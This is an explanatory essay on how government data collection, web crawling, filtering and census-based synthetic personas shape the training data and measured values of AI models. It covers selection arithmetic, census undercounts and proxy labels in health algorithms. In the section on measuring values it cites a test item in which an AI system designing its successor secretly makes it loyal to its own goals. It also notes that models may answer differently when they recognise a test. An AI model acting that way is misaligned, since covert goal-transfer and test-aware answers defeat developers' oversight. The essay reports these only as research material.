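# Who Chooses the Data: State-Directed Collection and the Values of AI Models

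## How a decision about collection reaches a model

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict text from a very large body of examples, called its corpus. Developers turn these models into assistants that answer questions, write code and summarise documents. An assistant's answers depend partly on the model's corpus, and governments have long influenced what people record and keep. They count populations, run archives and pay for libraries, but they also close files and take down websites. State-directed collection means data gathering that a government commissions, funds, requires by law, certifies or blocks.

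Concern about state-directed collection centres on model values, meaning a model's stable tendencies, as measured by tests, to favour some answers or actions over others. The term implies nothing about inner experience. For a government to shift those tendencies through data, its choice has to change the composition of the training data (the shares of different sources, topics, languages and viewpoints), and that change has to affect what the model does. Each step needs its own evidence. Anyone with the documents can check whether a choice changed the data, but finding out whether the data changed the model takes experiments.

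### From the world to an answer

| Step | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | People write, speak, fall ill and pay tax, and some of it leaves a trace | Mostly nobody, though schooling, law and fear of punishment all matter |
| Collection | A crawler, census, agency or archive records part of the trace | Crawl operators, statistical offices, agencies, libraries |
| Release | The holder publishes the records, sells them or keeps them closed | Ministries, publishers, website owners |
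| Filtering | Software drops text by language, format, topic or score | The model's developer, often with another team's rules |
| Weighting | Some text goes in several times, some once, some never | The developer |
| Pretraining | The model learns to predict the resulting text | The developer |
| Midtraining | The model continues on a smaller, selected set | The developer |
| Post-training | Example answers, preferences and rewards turn the predictor into an assistant | The developer, its annotators, and the makers of any other model that wrote the examples |

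The training data for most open models starts with Common Crawl, a non-profit whose software has copied billions of web pages. Common Crawl decides which sites to visit, and how deeply, using harmonic centrality, a score that is higher for sites that fewer links separate from the rest of the web. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) compared this rule with visiting sites in random order. When only a tenth of the pages could be collected, ordering sites by centrality yielded 0.7 to 1.8 times as many high-quality pages as random order, while an ideal order would have yielded 4 to 8 times as many as random order. Centrality is also related to language, so a site's language affects its chance of being visited before anyone has judged its content.

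States contribute text of their own. Administrative data are the records an agency keeps to do its work, such as tax, police, health or benefit files. They often contain a proxy label, which is a recorded quantity used in place of the one that matters, such as health spending in place of health need. State-coordinated media is news text that a government has scripted or curated, and it looks like any other news when a crawler collects it.

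The holder can refuse at the release step. A website owner does so with robots.txt, a small file that lists which crawlers may enter. Most dataset builders either ignore this file or follow only the version in place on the day of the crawl. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from Switzerland's public technical universities and national supercomputing centre, whose developers applied the refusals of January 2025 to crawls going back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens (words or pieces of words) and 4% of the multilingual ones. The developers checked the million largest English sites and the million largest non-English sites, and kept any site whose file they could not retrieve.

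Filtering removes far more than refusal does. *From Data to Device* (Gold, Schwirjow et al., 2026), which describes a small German-English model built at a Fraunhofer institute in Germany, gives the best step-by-step count. One Common Crawl snapshot held 2.3 billion documents, of which 19.2 million were in German. Rules about single lines cut these to 16.0 million. Rules about whole documents (enough words, ordinary word lengths, enough common function words, few bullet points) removed most of the rest, leaving 3.7 million. A blocklist of web addresses and a profanity filter, the two steps that look most like censorship, removed only about 1% each. Removing duplicates then halved the remainder to 1.87 million.

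Gold and colleagues then had a language model score 1.4 million documents from 0 to 5 for their usefulness in primary or secondary school teaching, and trained a classifier that needed less compute to score the rest. They required a score of at least 2, which only 17% of the words reached. They chose this threshold because small test models did better on German benchmarks with text scoring 2 or above than with text scoring 1 or above. The excluded text was often advertising, social media logs and index pages. Still, choosing text for its usefulness in classrooms involves a judgement about which German matters, and a developer made that judgement for efficiency.

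Other filters target content more directly. Hernández-Cano and colleagues dropped the 5% of documents with the highest predicted toxicity in each of nine languages, regardless of how toxic the web in that language was overall. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), which covers a model whose web text is English and Chinese, describes a classifier that detects "policy-prohibited data", a category that could cover both a company's rules and a government's. Filters also have unintended effects. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they can suppress legitimate text in dialects such as African American English.

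The weight given to each source can be almost accidental. For *OPEN-1B* (2026), a small model with a fully documented training run, the developers set each source's share in proportion to its size on disk, so the most plentiful material dominated. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, instead chose weights by experiment for a model from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data. They filtered 252.6 billion web documents to 38.8 billion, removed duplicates to reach 9.7 billion, and sorted these into 24 topics and 20 tiers of quality. Their examples of good text for the quality classifier were largely chatbot conversations and question-and-answer material. To set each topic's share, they trained many tiny models on different mixes, fitted a regression from mix to test score, and picked the mix with the best predicted result. This steeply raised the shares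 of science, mathematics and software. They also weighted documents by quality within each topic, and an illustrative curve repeats the best 5% seven times and discards the bottom 40%. They optimised for performance on benchmark tasks, not for resemblance to any population of writers or readers.

Training then runs in three stages. Pretraining is the first and largest, and in it the model learns to predict text. Olmo 3's pretraining covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining is a shorter stage on selected data. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that developers use the term loosely and defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training. Olmo 3's midtraining covered 100 billion tokens. General web pages made up 22.5% of the mix, and most of the rest was synthetic mathematics, code, questions and worked reasoning. Post-training comes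 last and usually consists of supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example answers; preference tuning, where it learns from pairs of better and worse answers; and reinforcement learning, where it learns from rewards.

The stage of training at which a text is added matters a good deal for a government with a modest corpus. Five billion tokens of official text would be less than a thousandth of Olmo 3's pretraining data but a twentieth of its midtraining data.

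### Five ways for a state to step in

- **Commission.** The government orders the gathering itself, as the United States does with its census every ten years.
- **Fund.** Public money pays others to gather: the Swiss institutions behind Apertus also produced training examples in Romansh, a national language with some tens of thousands of speakers.
- **Require deposit.** British law obliges publishers to give the British Library a copy of what they publish, and since 2013 this has extended to websites.
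- **Certify.** Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation accredits official statistics that meet its code of practice.
- **Withhold or delete.** In early 2025 US health agencies took down web pages and datasets to comply with a presidential order on gender.

Commissioning, funding, deposit, certification and deletion act at different points on the path from collection to model. Commissioning and funding bring in material that nobody would otherwise have recorded. Deposit covers a wide range of published material, whatever opinions it expresses, but misses everything unpublished. Certification adds no text, so it affects a model only if developers give the approved text more weight or feel safer using it. Only deletion can remove material altogether, and only if no one else kept a copy.

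### The arithmetic of selection

A single formula covers all of this. Let p(x) be the share of some item x in the world, where x may be a text, a person or an event. Let s(x) be its selection probability, the chance that it enters the dataset. The share of x in the data is then

q(x) = p(x)s(x) / Σ p(x)s(x)

where the sum runs over all items and makes the shares add up to one.

Suppose a population splits evenly between two views, A and B, and the two sides write equally often. Collectors pick up 90% of the texts supporting A and 30% of those supporting B, which amount to 45% and 15% of all the texts written. A therefore makes up 45 / 60 = 75% of the data and B 25%, although no one has altered any text.

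Several moderate steps can skew a corpus as a single heavy-handed one would, because a text's overall chance of surviving is the product of its chances at each stage. If there are equal amounts of two kinds of text, A and B, and collection, release and filtering each let through 90% of A and 60% of B, then 73% of A and 22% of B survive, and the corpus is about 77% A and 23% B.

Why would a model follow q? During pretraining it assigns a probability to each possible next token, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, write out the standard decomposition. With q for the training distribution and m for the model's own,

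average loss = H(q) + KL(q ‖ m)

H(q) is the entropy of the data, the unpredictability no model can remove. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far m is from q and is zero only when the two are identical. Lowering the loss therefore means moving m towards q. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) states as a proposition that the optimum of this objective is the distribution of the corpus. The expression does not include p, the world's distribution. In the example, a model that reproduced the true even split would have an average loss of 1 bit per choice between A and B, while one that reproduced the skewed 75 to 25 split would have a loss of 0.81 bits, so training favours the skewed model.

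The bias can be reversed under certain conditions. In *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008) invert the formula, giving each item a weight equal to the overall selection rate divided by the item's own, which is 1/s up to a constant. A gets a weight of 0.60 / 0.9 = 2/3 and B gets 0.60 / 0.3 = 2. The 75 A texts then count as 50 and the 25 B texts also count as 50, which restores the even split.

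But this correction requires knowing s. Cortes and colleagues estimate it by comparing the biased sample with a larger set drawn from the true distribution. If an item appears n times in the full set and m times in the sample, then s is about m/n. A statistical office that draws its own random sample doesn't need to estimate s, because it set the probabilities itself. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) notes that a known selection probability allows an exact correction. A web corpus has no record of these probabilities, and the full set needed to estimate them would be everything anyone wrote. A guess may correct only part of the bias. If the curator in the example believes that B was collected at a rate of 0.5 when the true rate was 0.3, the corrected mix is 62.5 to 37.5, about halfway between the biased mix and the true one.

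When s is small, reweighting also magnifies the quirks and mistakes of individual authors. At a rate of one in a thousand, each surviving text counts as a thousand texts. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) explains that reweighting lowers bias but raises variance. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) notes that the errors can become excessively large when selection is severe.

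Deliberate exclusion is harder to undo than neglect because reweighting works only when selection depends solely on things the record contains. If a censor removes articles for their opinions, weighting by newspaper, date and topic will not restore the balance, since the censor has removed more of one opinion than the other within each newspaper, date and topic. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026) makes this argument about drug discovery, where safety rules keep some compounds out of the experimental record.

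The method fails at s = 0. If B's rate falls from 0.3 to zero, the ratio in the corpus becomes 100 to 0. The weight would be one divided by zero, and there is no text to apply it to. Cortes and colleagues exclude this case by assumption. *Beyond survivorship bias* states that recovery at zero requires assumptions, or evidence from outside the archive. An item with a selection probability at or near zero is a blind spot, and no processing of the dataset can repair it. Someone has to collect the missing material, which is possible when a ministry has locked it away but impossible when nobody wrote it down or the last copy is gone. Developers also create blind spots. In the Olmo 3 illustration, the discarded 40% has a weight of zero.

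The formula requires a target p, and people can disagree about which one to use. The target could be the share of people who hold a view, the share of people who publish it, or the share of texts that argue for it. These are different numbers, so a corpus that matches one may badly misstate the others, and whether the corpus is biased depends on the target chosen.

### Where the argument stops

The arithmetic predicts that a model will imitate its corpus. A well-trained model will continue a neutral opening in the corpus's proportions, but it will mostly continue with B if the opening is written in the style of B's supporters. The 75 to 25 split is therefore an average over contexts, not an opinion the model holds. The split in its answers also depends on how developers draw them from the model, and becomes 100 to 0 if they always take the more likely of two answers. The formula covers the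 selection of text, so it leaves out steps that invent text. Gold and colleagues had a model rewrite middling web pages as textbooks and blog posts, and for the blog posts they instructed it to make something up from the keywords when a page offered too little.

Post-training is the larger gap between a decision about collection and a model's values. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same pretrained models on two public datasets and tracked their stance on topics such as immigration. WildChat consists of real conversations between users and an OpenAI chatbot, while Alpaca is synthetic and task-oriented. Training a three-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of the training steps. With Alpaca, that probability changed by only 0.01, and the probability of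 a supportive stance rose by 0.15. The pretraining corpus was the same in both runs. Bhatia and colleagues think the neutrality probably came from the OpenAI model that wrote WildChat's answers, which makes another company's earlier policy the likely source of the stance.

Preference tuning afterwards changed the model less, though on climate change one of the three tuning methods raised support by 0.27, which is not obviously small. In their account, the effect was smaller because the better and worse answers in a standard dataset express nearly the same values. Tuning did shift the model when they built pairs of answers with a clear difference in values.

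Pretraining data is still relevant. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.88 between the political stances in training data and those of the models across eight policy issues, already present in most models before post-training. A correlation over eight issues cannot show that the data caused the stances, but it fits poorly with the idea that models have no stances before post-training. Controlled experiments also find that the effects of pretraining text persist in weakened form. The formula alone does not determine how much persists or on which questions.

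### Measuring model values

All such findings depend on tests, and three kinds recur.

A forced choice presents a situation and two answers, one of which the researchers have marked in advance. Tice, Radmard and colleagues wrote 4,174 of these with a model's help for *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). In one, an AI system designing its successor must either give it the goals the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the system's own goals. The score is the share of questions on which the model picks the marked answer. This method has a weakness, because models respond to the position of an answer as well as its content. Tice and colleagues asked every question in both orders and in eight formats altogether, which is standard practice, but averaging over orders can conceal the problem because a model that always picks the first option scores 50%, the same as one that is undecided.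 *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) examines this failure. It also tested six models on 18 value trade-offs in Korean and English, and between two and six choices reversed with the language, depending on the model.

Stance questions test a model's position on an issue. Ceron and colleagues used 239 statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries, such as one on free childcare for at least three days a week. They put each statement in 72 wordings, sampled 30 answers to each wording, and condensed the resulting 2,160 answers into a score from −1 (always against) to 1 (always in favour). Bhatia and colleagues let the model answer freely on 550 questions across 11 topics, and had a second model label each reply as support, neutral or oppose. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the labels and agreed with 92%. Repeating a question in different wordings accounts for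 the effect of wording, but not for the model recognising what is being tested. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, describes evidence that models answer consistently when the wording makes the value under test obvious, and less consistently on everyday queries. This suggests that some of the consistency comes from models giving socially desirable answers when they recognise the question.

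Paired comparisons build a ranking out of many two-way choices. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item a strength. The chance that one item beats another is its own strength divided by the sum of both, so an item of strength 3 should beat one of strength 1 three times in four. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of taste in films, defends the method because models are trained to hedge on open questions of value and a forced choice leaves them no room to do so. The ranking does not establish that the same preferences turn up elsewhere. *STONIC* (2026) put 5,144 situations to models as ratings, as pairs and as free writing. In one situation, the response that won all eight paired comparisons differed from the one the model had favoured when rating responses singly. Where ratings and choices were linked, the link did not indicate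 what the model would write unprompted.

All three share one difficulty. Economists who ask people what they would pay for clean air can sometimes check the answers against real payments. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) applies the economists' standards to language models and finds that this check has no direct counterpart, because a model has nothing at stake when it answers. Whether the values a model states in a test match the choices it makes when carrying out tasks is an open empirical question. It matters more for models that send emails and spend money than for models that only talk.

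## What censuses count and leave out

Governments have argued over the census for longer than over any other kind of data collection. The United States has held one every ten years since 1790. Each census has its own forms, instructions to enumerators and, usually, political dispute, so historians can often tell who wanted a question asked and why. Censuses are therefore unusually good evidence of how a choice shapes what data contains. They are poorer evidence about AI models, which learn mostly from prose, although companies have recently begun turning census tables into prose for training.

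### Two accounts of official counting

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott argued that states count in order to make society legible. Officials who want to tax or conscript people need a description they can use from a distant office, and local life is rarely organized in a way that provides one. Scott's first example is German forestry from the late eighteenth century. Officials who cared about timber revenue recorded a forest as a volume of saleable wood, leaving out the fodder, berries and medicinal plants that villagers took from it. Foresters then planted new forests to match the tables, in rows of a single species, which grew well at first but badly in the second planting. Scott argues that officials record only what they need and may then remake the world to fit the record.

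Scott mostly sides with people who want the state to leave them alone. But people have often wanted an official record because it let them prove their age, inherit property or claim poor relief, and *Registration and Recognition* (2012), edited by Simon Szreter and Keith Breckenridge, collects many examples. English parish registers, which Thomas Cromwell ordered in 1538, served such purposes for centuries. Someone missing from the record may be hiding from the state, or may have tried to register and failed.

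In "Making Up People" (1986), the philosopher Ian Hacking argued that a new classification creates new ways to be a person. People learn the label, live up to it or resist it, and change enough that the experts have to revise their description. Hacking later called this the looping effect. For example, when Herbert Risley ran the 1901 census of British India, he had castes ranked by social standing. Caste associations responded by petitioning for a higher place, and some adopted new names and customs to support their claims.

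The influence of the census can be overstated. Norbert Peabody's "Cents, Sense, Census" (2001) describes household counts by caste in the kingdom of Marwar around 1660, long before British rule. A change in the figures may also come from the form rather than the people. Between 2010 and 2020, the number of Americans reporting two or more races rose from 9 million to 33.8 million. The Census Bureau attributes a substantial share of that rise to better question design, coding and processing, according to *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* (Contreras, 2026). Some of the people newly counted this way may have described themselves just as they had ten years before.

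### Choosing the categories

Race categories in the U.S. census have often followed somebody's theory or grievance. "Mulatto" was added in 1850 after Josiah Nott, an Alabama slave owner who suspected that Black and white people were different species, lobbied a senator for data on the lifespans of mixed-race people. According to a history by the U.S. Census Bureau, Congress required "quadroon" and "octoroon" as well for 1890. The Bureau classed Mexicans as white until 1930, when it gave them their own category, and classed them as white again in 1940.

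The current dispute is over standards that the Biden administration issued in 2024. They merge the separate questions on race and Hispanic origin into one, because many Latinos had been answering the race question with "Some other race". They also add a "Middle Eastern or North African" box for people whom agencies previously had to count as white. Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026) reports that some researchers worry the merged question will hide Black Latinos, while the Heritage Foundation, in its "Project 2025" agenda, feared that the new data would be skewed towards progressive ends. The White House budget office has since moved agencies' compliance deadline to September 2029. In May 2026, after repeated postponements, the Census Bureau abandoned its plan to adopt the new questions in the 2027 American Community Survey, its largest survey,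 according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection*.

The census selects every person with probability one, so it includes an American of Lebanese descent who ticks "white", but the data doesn't record that descent. Even a complete count therefore can't show how such people differ from other white Americans.

India's current census, by contrast, is the first since 1931 to record every caste (Kumar, 2026, *Caste returns to census after 1931*). Earlier censuses of independent India asked only about the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, official lists of groups entitled to special protection. The government published the 40 questions on 14 August 2026 and scheduled the count for September in snowbound Himalayan areas and for 2027 in the rest of the country. The form will probably carry no list of castes, so enumerators will write down whatever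 people say (The Pioneer, 2026, *Census 2027 to collect caste details for first time*).

Bhardwaj (2026) reports in *Is Caste Census Only In Name?* that opposition politicians want to know how the census can record caste as a free answer without lists prepared for each state. They have a point, because a separate caste survey in 2011 also took free answers and collected about 4.6 million different names, whereas the 1931 census had recognised 4,147 castes. The government never published the 2011 caste results. Somebody will have to decide which names to group together, and that may shape the final table more than the decision to ask about caste.

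### Whom the count misses

A census also misses people it was meant to include. The Bureau estimates how many by counting a sample of places again, and the U.S. Census Bureau's *How do we Conduct a Post-Enumeration Survey?* (2012) likens this to estimating the fish in a pond. You catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch some more and see how many carry a mark. In the Post-Enumeration Survey, interviewers work from their own list of addresses and the Bureau matches the people they find to the census, person by person. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) sets out the estimate:

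true population = (correct census count × correct survey count) / people in both

If a person's chance of being in the survey is unrelated to whether the census counted them, the survey should reach the same share of census-counted people as of all residents. Suppose that in one neighbourhood the census correctly counts 900 people, the survey finds 800, and 720 of these appear in both. The estimated population is 900 × 800 / 720 = 1,000, so the census reached 90% of residents. The survey lets a statistical office estimate its own selection probabilities, and no web corpus has such an estimate.

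For 2020 the national total was nearly right, 0.24% too low, which is within sampling error. But large errors had cancelled. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Releases Estimates of Undercount and Overcount in the 2020 Census* (2022), 18.8 million people do not appear as correct records, although the Bureau filled in some of them statistically, and about 1.6% of the people counted were duplicates. By group, with a minus sign for an undercount, the Bureau's net errors were:

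| Group | 2010 | 2020 | Change larger than sampling error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Indians and Alaska Natives on reservations | −4.88% | −5.64% | No |
| Hispanic | −1.54% | −4.99% | Yes |
| Black | −2.06% | −3.30% | No |
| Asian | 0.00% | +2.62% | Yes |
| Non-Hispanic white | +0.83% | +1.64% | Yes |

The 2020 U.S. census undercounted renters by 1.48% and overcounted homeowners by 0.43%. The National Academies panel says that undercounts rose substantially for Black people, Hispanic people, and American Indians on reservations, but the Census Bureau's tests firmly support this only for Hispanic people. The survey used to estimate these errors was smaller than in 2010, met more refusals during the pandemic, and had standard errors 60 to 80% larger.

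The formula also has a weakness, because it assumes that the two counts are independent. If the example neighbourhood had 50 more people who never open the door to any official, the estimate would still be 1,000, though 1,050 people would live there. Something similar seems to happen with small children. The survey put the undercount of children under five at 2.79%, but a calculation from births, deaths and migration put it at 5.4%. The survey's figure is probably lower because parents who leave a baby off one form also leave it off the other. The survey also leaves out college dormitories, nursing homes and remote Alaska.

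Even where the Bureau can estimate the error, it cannot legally use a sample to correct the counts used to divide seats in the House of Representatives among the states, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1999 that the Census Act forbids it. The National Academies panel cites a simulation of how the 2020 seats would be divided if the estimated errors were removed. In that simulation, Minnesota and Rhode Island each lost a seat and Colorado did not gain one.

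### Refusing to count

France counts everybody but does not record their ethnicity. A 1978 law forbids most processing of data on racial or ethnic origin, and in 2007 the Constitutional Council struck down a clause that would have allowed an exception for studies of diversity. Researchers may still use facts such as birthplace and nationality. In 2008 and 2009, the large survey *Trajectoires et Origines* asked where people's parents came from, which identifies the children of immigrants but not the grandchildren. Its second edition, ten years later, had to ask about grandparents as well. The demographer Hervé Le Bras defended the French position with an argument close to Hacking's, that official ethnic categories harden the divisions they describe. His colleague Patrick Simon replied that discrimination continues without the categories and is only harder to measure.

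Lebanon registers citizens by religious sect but has not held a full census since 1932, under French rule. That count showed a narrow Christian majority, and for decades parliament had six Christian seats for every five Muslim ones, until the Taif Agreement of 1989 made the numbers equal. In "The Lebanese Census of 1932 Revisited" (1999), Rania Maktabi showed that the majority depended partly on whom officials treated as Lebanese, since they included many emigrants. The state has not held another census because a new total would threaten the agreed division of power. Analysts can still estimate the present balance from voter rolls, which list each voter's sect, but these are an inferior substitute for a census.

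### The citizenship question and the fight over 2030

In March 2018 the US Commerce Secretary, Wilbur Ross, announced that the 2020 census would ask every household about citizenship. He said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Opponents expected immigrant households to stop responding, and government experts predicted an undercount of about 6.5 million people, according to WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt*. The legal article *Nonsensus* cites an internal Census Bureau study, done before the question was on any form, in which field staff and test respondents described an unprecedented surge of fear about confidentiality among immigrants.

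In June 2019, the Supreme Court ruled in *Department of Commerce v. New York* that Ross had not violated the Constitution's census clause or the Census Act by reinstating the citizenship question, according to SCOTUSblog's summary of the case. He lost because the evidence did not match his explanation for the question. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that agencies owe the public "genuine justifications for important decisions" (quoted in The Texas Tribune's *U.S. Supreme Court puts census citizenship question on hold*, 2019). Ross's department dropped the question from the 2020 census, but the ruling left a later administration free to ask the same question as long as it gave its real reason.

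The predicted damage from a citizenship question is less certain than either side suggested. In the summer of 2019, the Census Bureau sent test forms to about 480,000 households and randomly chose which forms included the question. Overall response rates differed by half a percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance, but the question produced small, detectable drops in areas with many Hispanic residents or noncitizens. The test didn't include door-to-door visits, where fear might matter more. The actual census omitted the question and still missed 5% of Hispanic residents. The long public fight may have frightened people, but the pandemic also disrupted the count, and nobody can cleanly separate the two effects.

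The U.S. Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), a rule proposed in September for the 2030 census, would exclude foreign citizens without a green card (permanent residence) from the count used to divide House seats. No earlier census has left residents out because of their immigration status. The rule would also remove the questions on race and ethnicity and bar one on sexual orientation. The Bureau argues that a count for apportionment should be "colorblind". Contreras reports two more practical reasons, that a shorter form might raise response rates and that existing government records can supply some of the answers.

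One proposed change would define a person's "usual residence" as the place where they had lawfully spent the most days between 3 January and 1 April, and their tax records should match. *The proposal* (2026), from Hands Off Our Census, a campaign against the rule, points out that those are winter months, so people who spend the cold season in the South would be counted there instead of in the northern states where they live for most of the year.

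Federal race data would survive in some form, because the American Community Survey could still ask about race and the Bureau could draw on other records. People now report their own race. If the Bureau filled it in from other records, an agency's earlier classification would replace the person's answer, and Contreras notes that the proposal does not say whether this would happen. The Bureau received nearly 150,000 comments by the deadline of 2 November, most of them hostile according to the tally in The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026), though people who write to a federal agency are not a representative sample of the public. The rule is still a proposal. The Bureau must give Congress its list of topics by April 2027 and the exact questions by April 2028, and a new president could undo the whole plan in 2029.

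Agencies can withdraw data much faster than they can rewrite a rule. Health agencies removed pages in January 2025 to comply with the order on gender, and the national survey of risky behaviour among high-school students went offline with them. A federal judge ordered the pages back within two weeks, and the Harvard Law School Library published copies of more than 300,000 datasets from the government's data portal. Copies can't replace data that agencies stop collecting. In September 2025 the Department of Agriculture ended its yearly report on how many households struggle to afford food, after about thirty years.

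### Reasons to stay off the list

The case against counting ethnicity or religion rests on how states have used such records. Dutch municipalities kept thorough population registers that listed residents' names, addresses and religion, and the German occupiers used them to find Jews. About three-quarters of the country's Jews died in the Holocaust. William Seltzer and Margo Anderson reviewed this and similar cases in "The Dark Side of Numbers" (2001). Germany's Central Council of Sinti and Roma opposes official ethnic statistics because Nazi researchers registered its members' families before the deportations.

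The anonymous tables that a census office publishes can also be used against a group, even though they don't name people as the Dutch registers did. In 1942 the US Census Bureau gave the army block-by-block counts of Japanese Americans, which were enough to plan their removal from the West Coast.

People may also want to be counted in one respect but not in another. In a letter to the Bureau, MALDEF (2026), a Latino civil rights organisation, supported keeping the race and ethnicity questions but objected to a possible question on legal status. MALDEF uses the race and ethnicity answers in voting-rights lawsuits, where they can help the people who gave them, whereas an answer about legal status could get a person deported.

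### From census tables to invented people

Official counts now reach training data by a short route. A synthetic persona is a description of an invented person, which developers use to make a language model write more varied examples. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas* describes the usual method. A probabilistic graphical model, which is a set of linked probability tables, first draws the facts of a life, and a language model then writes the biography. With three attributes the draw would look like this:

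P(region, age, job) = P(region) × P(age | region) × P(job | age, region)

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-USA* (2025) contains 6 million personas aligned with Census Bureau and labour statistics, and the company also has sets for Japan, Brazil, France and other countries.

In June 2026 the Vietnamese technology company FPT, working with NVIDIA, released 900,000 more personas. FPT's *Introducing Nemotron Personas Vietnam Dataset* says that the mix of people by province, sex and age comes from the national statistical yearbook, while the links between attributes such as education and income come from FPT's own data. Each record contains nine persona descriptions, so 900,000 personas would be 100,000 invented people, which matches the number of records in NVIDIA's listing.

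An undercount has a fairly small effect on the personas. If the developers used 2020 census shares without adjustment, a million American personas that should include 200,000 Hispanic people would include about 190,500. A missing category does more damage, because an attribute with no table has no term in the formula. The formula can't sample it, and nobody can ask for more personas that have it. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-India-Extended* lists religion, languages, education and occupation among the statistics it follows, but not caste, though the list is open-ended. India's most recent full caste table is from 1931. Caste would probably still appear in the personas, because many Indian surnames signal it and the language model has to invent family backgrounds, but in proportions that no one chose or checked.

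Developers can fill some gaps in official statistics, as FPT did with its own data on how attributes go together, but they can also create new ones. In its announcement, FPT promotes the Vietnamese set to retailers by citing regional differences among consumers, from the northern highlands to the Mekong Delta. By FPT's own description, however, the set covers six cities and provinces, none of them in the northern highlands, where many of the country's ethnic minorities live. Vietnam's census covers those provinces and records ethnicity, so the state did not cause this gap.

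The prose adds a language model's generalisations about demographic groups. FPT's sample persona is a 55-year-old retired teacher in Ho Chi Minh City, with her ethnicity given as Kinh, the national majority. Her biography says that women aged 50 to 64 in the city tend to choose gentle exercise such as yoga, and that the city's Kinh people preserve traditional values through festivals. The yearbook supplied her age, sex and province, but contains nothing about yoga.

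At least one persona collection is used in training models. According to NVIDIA's documentation, Nemotron-Personas seeds the prompts in a dataset that teaches the company's Nemotron models when to refuse a request. The developers wanted the dangerous requests to come from all sorts of people, so that a model would not learn to refuse only the obviously suspicious ones. Census tables therefore affect which kinds of people make the requests that a model learns to refuse. This is a documented path from an official category to a training example, but it does not show any change in the model's values. Testing for such a change would require training the same model with and without the category and comparing what the two versions refuse.

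## Government records as training data

A census asks everyone the same questions, but a government gets most of its information about people when they pay tax, see a doctor, claim a benefit or get arrested. These administrative data cost little extra to collect, can cover the same person for years, and don't rely on people remembering details such as last year's income for an interviewer. Denmark has drawn its whole census from administrative registers since 1981.

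An administrative record exists only because someone had contact with an agency. It uses the agency's categories and contains what the agency needed for its own work. A person's chance of appearing in these records depends on whether they fall ill, whether they can get to a clinic and where the police patrol. Unlike the selection probabilities in a survey, that chance is usually unknown.

Accurate records can still mislead when someone reuses them for another purpose. Australia's tax office records income by the year, which is all it needs. Between 2016 and 2019, the welfare agency divided those annual figures by 26 to estimate what benefit claimants had earned each fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 from July to December and then lost their job had no income while on benefits, but the calculation assigned them A$1,000 for every fortnight of the year, so the agency told them to repay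 a debt. The government later conceded that the scheme, known as Robodebt, was unlawful. It involved no machine learning, but a model trained to find overpayments from the same annual figures would have the same problem.

### Spending in place of need

The best-documented case of a proxy label comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers use commercial software to identify patients who need extra help, and such tools cover about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019) examined one tool's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The tool used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical spending the following year. The hospital treated this prediction as a measure of need. It automatically put forward patients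 above the 97th percentile for a programme with dedicated nurses and extra appointments, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

Only 29% of the sample was on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for older people, so most of the claims were private. But the mechanism does not depend on who owns the records.

At the 97th percentile of the program's scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than white patients with the same score. The program did predict spending well, which was the task its makers had set. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But its forecasts were biased as a measure of health, because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions.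 They had less inpatient surgery and specialist care, and more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues list possible reasons, such as transport, work, doctors' attitudes and patients' distrust of doctors, but their data can't separate them.

They then trained three new models on the same patients by the same method, changing only what each model predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

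| Quantity predicted | Black share of group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the Black share of the patients put forward, while those patients' share of costs fell by about a quarter. A separate simulation moved sicker Black patients ahead of healthier white ones until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share from 17.7% to 46.5%, but the simulation used patients' actual health that year, which a real program has to predict.

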